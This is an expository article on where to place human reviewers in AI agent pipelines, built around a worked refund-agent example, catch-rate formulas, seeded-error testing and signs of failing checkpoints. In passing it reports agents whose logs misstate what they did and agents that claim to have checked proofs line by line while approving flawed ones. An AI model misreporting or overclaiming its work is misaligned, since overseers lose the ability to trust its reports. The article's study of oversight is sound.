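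Showing every tool call creates a different problem, because the reviewer may miss the one that matters among hundreds. More detail also doesn't help if it comes from an inaccurate log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a participant who had an agent order food. The agent's log recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

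More technical detail isn't always better for reviewers, who sometimes need a broader view. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use that ran 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, all of which passed during most of its silent failures. The team found these failures most productively by having a person look at the product as a user would, and made this a weekly half-hour session. This is one team's account of its own system.

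Reviewers need the right information on the screen to catch an error, but that isn't enough, because people can look at evidence without using it. Many of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied did the same.

### Where catching an error matters most

Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Like the advice from AWS, this would have a person review the refund agent's large payments before they are made.

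These features don't directly predict catch rates. Suppose the agent sends $20 to one wrong account and $2,000 to another. The second error does a hundred times the harm, but the reviewer sees the same kind of account number on the same screen. Without a second record to check it against, the reviewer will probably miss both errors. Anthropic's testers likewise caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A large *h* makes each catch more valuable, but the review still prevents little harm if *c* is close to zero.

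Potential harm can affect catch rates indirectly, because people may try harder when more is at stake. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that they would have checked more in a high-stakes task. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that software practitioners adjusted their oversight to the risk, but also to the time available. One described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. Extra effort can't reveal an error if the reviewer has nothing to compare the output with.

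Whether a step can be reversed determines how late a catch can still be useful. A clerk can review a refund the next morning if the shop can still recall it, and by then a customer complaint may have exposed the error. If the shop can't recall refunds, the clerk has to review each one before it is sent. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for approval after an irreversible action.

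Undoing an action can also take more than restoring the agent's own earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another run, the agent had changed the name of a chat account, and restoring the agent's state would not have changed the name back. In many others, the error was in a plan that the restored agent would have followed again.

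Raters would also disagree if they labelled steps by risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether each of 125 agent actions was too risky to run automatically, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.52).

Placing review at the riskiest steps may show reviewers more bad actions without making them better at handling those actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

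### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Many systems send a case to a person when the agent's confidence is low. Zhou and colleagues list this among the common triggers for human review, alongside sensitive data and irreversible operations. In a simple version, the agent gives a confidence level with each result, and software accepts the result if that level reaches a set threshold and otherwise sends it to a reviewer.

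Unlike the taxonomy, this method selects individual cases instead of kinds of step.

Let *k* be the share of cases that the software accepts without review, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *s* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The reliability of the whole system is then

*R* = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *s*.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied this method to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, an agent searched an intensive care patient's record to decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases, with a target reliability of 76%, and tested it on the other half.

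OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, but needed different amounts of it to reach the target:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance of higher confidence in a correct verdict than in a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent for human review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted without review, as a share of all cases | 13% | 11% |
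| Lowest *s* that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The second row explains most of the difference. A model whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy would score 50% in that row. Sonnet 5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, so fewer of its cases had to go to a person. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

No person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, including those with correct verdicts before review. Their results therefore show how many cases would reach a reviewer, but not how many errors the reviewer would catch. If the models were as accurate in the second half of the cases as in the first, reviewers would have to correct about 72% of the errors that GPT-5.4 sent them and 82% of those from Sonnet 5 to reach 90%, without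 changing any correct verdicts to wrong ones. People rarely caught that many in the experiments on finished work. At the lowest passing values of *s*, reviewers would have to correct about 45% of the errors from GPT-5.4 and 40% of those from Sonnet 5, which is more realistic.

The method may also make errors easier to catch, because they make up more of what the reviewer sees. By the same calculation, about 54% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 sent for review were wrong, compared with about 28% of all its verdicts. The research on rare targets suggests that people would find a larger share of the errors in the verdicts sent for review than in the full set.

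Confident errors are the weak point because they never reach a reviewer. The software accepted roughly half of GPT-5.4's wrong verdicts and more than 40% of Sonnet 5's. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows how an agent can be confident about an error it has just read. Researchers gave a model a mathematical proof with a flawed step and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step in its correct form in its report, and often claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The refund agent could similarly apply the 30-day rule to the late heater without noticing the delivery date, and it would then have no reason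 to report doubt.

The agent's confidence can therefore help estimate *p*, the chance that a particular case contains an error, but not the harm from that error or the reviewer's chance of noticing it. Even better agents will still need good reviewers if the target is demanding. With the assumed 90%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases for review to meet a target of 85%.

### What the levels still get right

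Rasmussen's levels can serve as a proxy for several of these features. For each feature, the table shows what an engineer can usually expect at a knowledge-based step.

| Feature | Part of the formula it affects | Usual situation at a knowledge-based step |
|---|---|---|
| Visible evidence of failure | *c* | Weak, because a wrong judgement can look reasonable |
| Cost of checking | *c* | High, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning |
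| Frequency of errors | *p* and *c* | Higher per case than at routine steps |
| Information on the reviewer's screen | *c* | No usual pattern; it depends on the screen |
| Harm and reversibility | *h* | No usual pattern; they depend on the action |
| Agent's stated confidence | *p* | Unknown, because the studies above did not compare levels |

An engineer can label a step before the agent has run, when there are no logs for estimating error rates. The label then gives a reasonable first guess at how common errors will be and how long a proper review will take. It can also help the engineer decide what to give the reviewer. For example, a clerk checking an account number mainly needs a second record, while a clerk judging an exceptional claim needs time and knowledge of the business.

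The label predicts the catch rate poorly because the features behind it have opposite effects. Reviewers are more likely to notice errors when errors are frequent, and less likely when the evidence is weak or checking is laborious. Which effect is larger varies from step to step, which may be why catch rates vary so much within a level, as they did among the coding tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*.

### How to test the taxonomy directly

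An experiment with the refund agent's work could separate these effects. Researchers would plant errors at all three levels, in copied account numbers, applications of the refund policy and exceptional decisions. Two people would independently label the steps beforehand, and the main analysis would use only the steps they agreed on.

The researchers would then make the other features equal across the levels. One item in ten would contain an error at each level, and every error would cost the shop $100 and be equally easy to reverse. Half of the errors at each level would be visible, meaning that a document contradicting the agent's work appears on the same screen as the work. For the other half, the document would be elsewhere in the case file. To equalise checking time, the researchers could time a separate group of clerks as they confirm each error, then choose errors with similar times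 at each level.

Every reviewer would work on all three levels in random order, without knowing how many errors to expect. If the level matters, catch rates will differ between levels even among errors that are equally visible. If visibility matters more, catch rates will differ more between visible and hidden errors than between levels.

The experiment would take a lot of reviewing time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true catch rates of 40% and 60%, the researchers would need about 95 seeded errors at each level, and more if they accounted for correlation between each reviewer's answers. With one error in ten items, each level would need 950 items. At eight minutes each, the exceptional claims alone would take about 127 hours to review. If errors were as rare as one in 1,000, each level would need 95,000 items, which helps explain why most experiments make errors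 much more common than they are in real work.

Making the features equal also removes the taxonomy's practical advantage, which is that its labels stand in for those features. The researchers would therefore need a second sample of unaltered errors that the agent made by itself. They could use the levels alone to predict which of these errors a new group of reviewers would catch, then do the same using visibility, checking effort and frequency. The taxonomy could fail the test with equal features and still do well on this second sample. Engineers would then have good reason to keep using it for pipelines that have no error records yet.

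## How would one place reviewers in a working pipeline?

A company can place reviewers by estimating how much loss a minute of their time prevents at each step. The formula *p* × *h* × *c* gives the harm that one review prevents, but reviewing an exceptional refund may take 20 times as long as reviewing an account number. Dividing by the length of the review makes the steps comparable:

*v* = *p* × *d* × *L* / *m*.

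Here *v* is the value of one reviewer minute, *p* is the chance that an item still contains an error when the reviewer sees it, *d* is the catch rate (the *c* of the earlier formula), *L* is the loss that a catch avoids, and *m* is the minutes per review. *L* can be smaller than the full harm, because a clerk who finds a wrong payment the next morning may recover only part of the money.

### A thousand refund claims

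Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims, of which 200 are exceptional, and the shop has 600 minutes of clerks' time for review. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Step | Items | *p* | *d* | *L* | *m* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the amount and account | 1,000 | 1% | 15% | $400 | 0.25 | $2.40 |
| Apply the refund policy | 1,000 | 3% | 50% | $100 | 1 | $1.50 |
| Judge an exceptional case | 200 | 15% | 40% | $150 | 5 | $1.80 |
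| Release the payment | 1,000 | 0.5% | 30% | $1,000 | 0.5 | $3.00 |

A minute of review saves the most money on payments, so the shop would start there. Reviewing all 1,000 payments takes 500 minutes and saves $1,500. The other 100 minutes are enough to review 400 extractions, which saves another $240, for a total of $1,740. Under the SRK proposal, the clerks would spend all 600 minutes on exceptional claims, reviewing 120 of the 200 and saving $1,080.

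This ranking depends on the catch rates at the two routine steps. If the clerks tire, as Anthropic's testers seemed to over a long session, and catch only 5% of errors in payments and extractions, the payments-first plan saves only $330, far less than SRK placement. The two plans save the same amount when the catch rate at both steps is about 16%. The labels are the same in every version of the example, so the shop has to measure the catch rate to choose between the plans.

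The formula also leaves out the cost of stopping correct work. If clerks wrongly hold up 2% of correct payments, at $10 each, the value of a minute spent reviewing payments falls from $3.00 to about $2.60. Adding up savings across steps assumes that the errors are separate, but a wrong account number can cause a wrong payment. If a clerk catches the wrong number at extraction, there is no resulting payment error to catch later.

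*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to decide which of an AI's answers a person should review. It multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how readily a reviewer could correct it and by the error's impact, then divides by the cost of the review. The paper points out that reviewing the answers with the highest values first is a shortcut. Finding the best set of reviews for a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit a limited space. The shortcut loses little when each review uses a tiny part of the budget, as it does here.

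A test of this idea used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers. But the evidence contained a definite correction for only about 43 of the errors in the risk queue, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue. No people took part, and fixed rules decided which errors a reviewer could have corrected.

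In the run broken down by error type, the better queue never reached answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. The payments-first plan has the same problem, since no clerk ever looks at an exceptional claim. The shop should therefore set aside some review time for a random sample at every step.

### How long each review should take

The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* borrows a formula from search theory:

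*d* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*m*/*κ*</sup>,

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If clerks catch 40% of errors in five minutes, *κ* is about 9.8 minutes, and a ten-minute review would catch 64%. But the shop could then review only 60 exceptional claims, and would save $864 instead of $1,080. Spending three minutes on each of the 200 claims would catch 26% of errors and save about $1,190.

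Shorter reviews look better here because the formula assumes the clerk starts finding errors immediately. Suppose the clerk first needs two minutes to read the file. To catch 40% of errors in a five-minute review, the clerk must then find them faster, in the remaining three minutes. A three-minute review leaves one minute for searching, so it would catch about 16% of errors, and the saving would fall to about $700. A shop that wants to shorten its reviews should first measure the catch rate at the new length.

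### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The shop can put seeded errors into the clerks' ordinary work and count how many they catch. To estimate a catch rate near *d* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *d* × (1 − *d*) / *e*²

seeded errors. For a rate near 15% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196. If the shop seeds 3% of extractions, clerks will meet that many in about 6,500 reviews, which take 27 hours.

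Exceptional claims take much more work to test. Measuring a rate near 40% to the same margin takes about 369 seeded errors. A margin of ten points reduces that to 92. If the shop seeds an error in one claim in ten, the clerks will need about 77 hours to review enough claims to reach 92 errors.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough to choose between plans. If the catch rate for extractions stays at 15%, the payments-first plan beats SRK placement as long as clerks catch more than about 17% of payment errors. If they catch 30%, testing them with about 48 seeded errors gives a margin of error of 13 points, which is just enough to settle the choice.

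Airports have long used this method. Their software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags.

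The researchers found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the tests were hard enough, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is adequate for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 tests, depending on the period. The shop's 196 seeded errors could therefore be used to measure the team's catch rate, but would be too few to judge individual clerks.

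The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the fake threats. Earlier research found that about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic. Frequent fake threats may also keep screeners more alert, so the catch rate could fall when the tests stop.

The result depends largely on how hard the seeded errors are to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, and most of the AI reviewers caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. The shop's seeded errors should therefore include missing information, such as a summary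 without the delivery date. The most realistic ones would be errors the agent has made before, copied into other claims.

The software has to remove each seeded error after the clerk decides, so that no customer gets a wrong refund. The clerk should then review the claim again without the error, just as the airport's screeners had to recheck an X-ray after they spotted a fake threat. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only in these tests may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no fake threat in it. A clerk who reports a problem and learns that nobody planted it might likewise dismiss it as a false alarm.

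The shop can use the same tests to improve its procedures. It could compare catch rates early and late in a shift to decide how long clerks should review without a break. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes as they keep working. The shop could also test whether clerks do better when they decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. Deciding first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

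### Estimating how often the agent is wrong

To estimate *p*, the shop can audit a random sample of the agent's work, giving the auditor enough time and records to find nearly every error. The sample should show the work before any clerk changed it. If the auditor also sees what the clerks decided, the audit gives a second estimate of their catch rate, based on real errors.

If the true error rate were 0.5%, an audit of 1,000 payments would find about five wrong ones. But five errors in 1,000 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so a minute spent reviewing payments could be worth from $1 to $7. An audit of 200 exceptional claims that found 30 errors would put the error rate between 10% and 20%, and the value of a minute spent reviewing them between $1.20 and $2.40. The shop can't be sure from these audits which step should get review time first.

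A new pipeline has no audits yet. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a published benchmark result and updating it as the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose the shop gives a benchmark error rate of 3% the same weight as 100 audited claims, then audits 200 claims of its own and finds ten errors. The new estimate is (3 + 10) / (100 + 200), or 4.3%. The shop's own results count for more as it adds audits.

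The shop also needs to decide in advance what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI-written notes of medical consultations. The share flagged as defective rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. If the shop's auditors count awkwardly worded emails to customers as errors, *p* will rise but the average loss per error will fall. The shop should use the same definition when it measures the catch rate.

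When the agent's error rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume a higher one. In the main example in *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times as reliable as it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including time spent dealing with missed errors later. A reviewer who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses about seven minutes. The paper also tested an AI reviewer on documents with nine figures to check. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Human reviewers might react less strongly to a wrong error rate.

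### When software should do the check

Rhodes advises giving a step an automatic check only if someone can write one that reads a record the agent can't change. Zhu and Cai add that these checks are easier when the agent acts through a structured command. If the agent sends the payment system an order number, an account and an amount, the system can reject a second refund for the same order or an amount above the purchase price. If the agent clicks through a website instead, the software must first work out what each click will do.

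*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a publicly shared workflow that tracks invoice payments. A language model reads each invoice. Software then checks the format of the result, looks for duplicates and matches the invoice to a database. If the match is ambiguous, the workflow messages a person and waits for a decision.

Automatic checks would change the ranking of the refund steps. Suppose software catches 90% of the errors in extraction and payment. If each catch avoids the full loss in the table, this saves $8,100, far more than the clerks could save in 600 minutes under any plan. The value of a reviewer minute falls to $0.24 for extractions and $0.30 for payments, because few errors remain. Exceptional claims then rank first, at $1.80 a minute. SRK placement is therefore the right plan when the routine steps have good automatic checks, but it can be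 the wrong one otherwise.

Software also creates work for reviewers, who have to clear its false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of the payments and each flag takes five minutes to clear, the clerks lose about 100 of their 600 minutes.

Reviewers also have to handle correct flags properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme. When reviewers checked only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors the AI had flagged, and 21 reached it if they corrected all of them. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% made the same difference. When other cases also received ordinary review, 24 to 27 jurisdictions reached the target, because reviewers could find errors the AI had missed.

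The shop should test the software with seeded errors too, which is easy because software can process thousands of them without fatigue. Dropping human review requires stronger evidence. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below *q*, the shop needs about 3/*q* consecutive error-free audits. In the example from *Counting the Bandages*, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and showing that the rate is that low takes 352 error-free audits. Showing that fewer than 0.05% of payments are wrong would take about 6,000.

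### Reviewing the brief and the plan

An error in the agent's instructions can affect every claim. Suppose the shop's brief gives customers 30 days from purchase to return an item, but the policy allows 30 days from delivery. The agent will wrongly refuse the claim for the late heater and every claim like it. A clerk who checks those decisions against the brief will miss the error, because the decisions follow the brief.

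In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants reviewed finished agent runs, including one whose prompt omitted a requirement to list non-fiction books on a separate sheet. To notice the omission, a reviewer had to know what the user wanted as well as what the prompt said.

A review of the brief can be very valuable because *L* includes every later error that it prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the brief contains an error that would spoil 30 claims at $100 each, and a manager who reads it for 20 minutes has a 30% chance of noticing. Each minute is then worth

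0.10 × 0.30 × $3,000 / 20 = $4.50,

which is more than at any of the four steps. People are often bad at spotting faulty plans, however. At the 11% rate that one group managed in the currency task of He and colleagues, the value falls to $1.65.

Early checks can also save time while the agent is working. Many agent errors occur early but surface late, by which time the agent may have built a lot of work on them. Zhou and colleagues developed a model that schedules human checks. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time needed to confirm the work so far to the expected time for finding an error, correcting it and redoing the later steps. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the schedule with the lowest total time. In one five-step example, the first two steps each had a 70% chance of success and the others 85% or 90%. Once a person had confirmed the first step, the model scheduled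 checks after the second and third steps and a final check at the end.

In a test of the method with 48 people and simulated agents, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The intermediate checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

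These results favour early checks, but they rest on generous assumptions. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so there was nearly always one to find. The model also assumes that people never misjudge a step they check. If they caught 40% of errors, they would often approve a wrong step and then look for the cause of the error in the wrong place.

Early interruptions can also cause harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested automatic interventions in agents' work. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single instruction to go back often made the agent abandon a correct answer.

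Settling unclear requirements is probably better than asking a working agent to think again. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) looks for ambiguities when an agent reads a plan before carrying it out. If an important choice is still open, the agent must ask the user before starting any work that depends on it. The refund agent could ask whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and a manager would need to answer only once.

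### Before, during or after the work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, compares three times at which people can oversee an agent. In steering, people set its instructions, limits and permissions before it starts. In real-time monitoring, they watch it work and can intervene. In post-hoc auditing, they examine the results and records afterwards. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks.

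One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's averages were within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors. The refund agent could misread a delivery date and still decide one claim correctly, then get the next one wrong.

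Auditing an agent's process can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that its explanation can be incomplete or wrong.

For monitoring, they recommend showing people a few well-chosen cues instead of everything the agent does. A researcher in the laboratory used a graph of the movement of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, the analysis contains an error. But the graph can look normal even when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when one programming language counts from zero and another from one. Because the researcher was demonstrating a way to check an analysis,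 not supervising an agent live, the example is better evidence for choosing good cues than for real-time monitoring. A useful cue for the refund clerks might be the share of refund requests for late deliveries that the agent has refused that day.

People who steer an agent have to decide how much to specify. The laboratory compared short prompts, which gave the agent a goal and the data, with long ones that also explained the method. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the long one. Writing down every detail also takes people's time, which reduces the benefit of using an agent. The researchers had another reason to avoid long prompts, which was to test whether the agent could work out the method itself, but that reason doesn't apply to a shop deciding whether to give its agent the refund policy.

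The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and gives no catch rates, so it can't show which timing catches the most errors, but it does help match the timing to the problem. The shop can use steering for errors it can foresee that would affect many claims, such as the wrong starting date for the 30 days. Payments it can't recall need a check before they go out. Auditing suits decisions the shop can reverse. It can also reveal errors nobody expected, which the shop can then prevent by changing the instructions.

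The formula accounts for the cost of delayed review. If the shop reviews payments the next morning and can recover only 60% of the money, *L* falls from $1,000 to $600 and the value of a reviewer minute falls from $3.00 to $1.80, the same as for exceptional claims.

### Signs of a failing checkpoint

A pipeline can include a human checkpoint that catches no errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, requires human involvement to be active and not a "rubber stamp". Otherwise, the law can treat the decision as fully automated.

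*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether oversight works. Tests give better evidence but require expertise in running studies with people. A company can begin by looking for these signs of failure:

- Reviewers reject seeded errors about as often as they reject correct work. If they stop 5% of each, they are not telling them apart.
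- The typical review is shorter than the time it takes to open and read the evidence.
- The catch rate drops during a shift, or when the queue gets longer.
- Customers or auditors keep finding errors in work that reviewers approved.
- Some risky actions never reach the checkpoint. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, note that most systems keep approval separate from the workflow, so nothing confirms that every risky path went through it. Their design checks for a valid approval immediately before the action runs.
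- Nobody can establish what the reviewer saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that logs may not preserve the evidence behind an approval, which makes it hard to tell whether the reviewer overlooked an error or never had the chance to see it.
- Reviewers can object but can't stop the agent. The law firm DLA Piper lists the authority to override or suspend a system among the points in the EDPS's 2026 checklist on human oversight.
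- The same error comes back after reviewers have corrected it. The checklist also asks whether organisations look for the root cause of failures.
- Reviewers no longer do the work they are checking, like the lawyer in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them.
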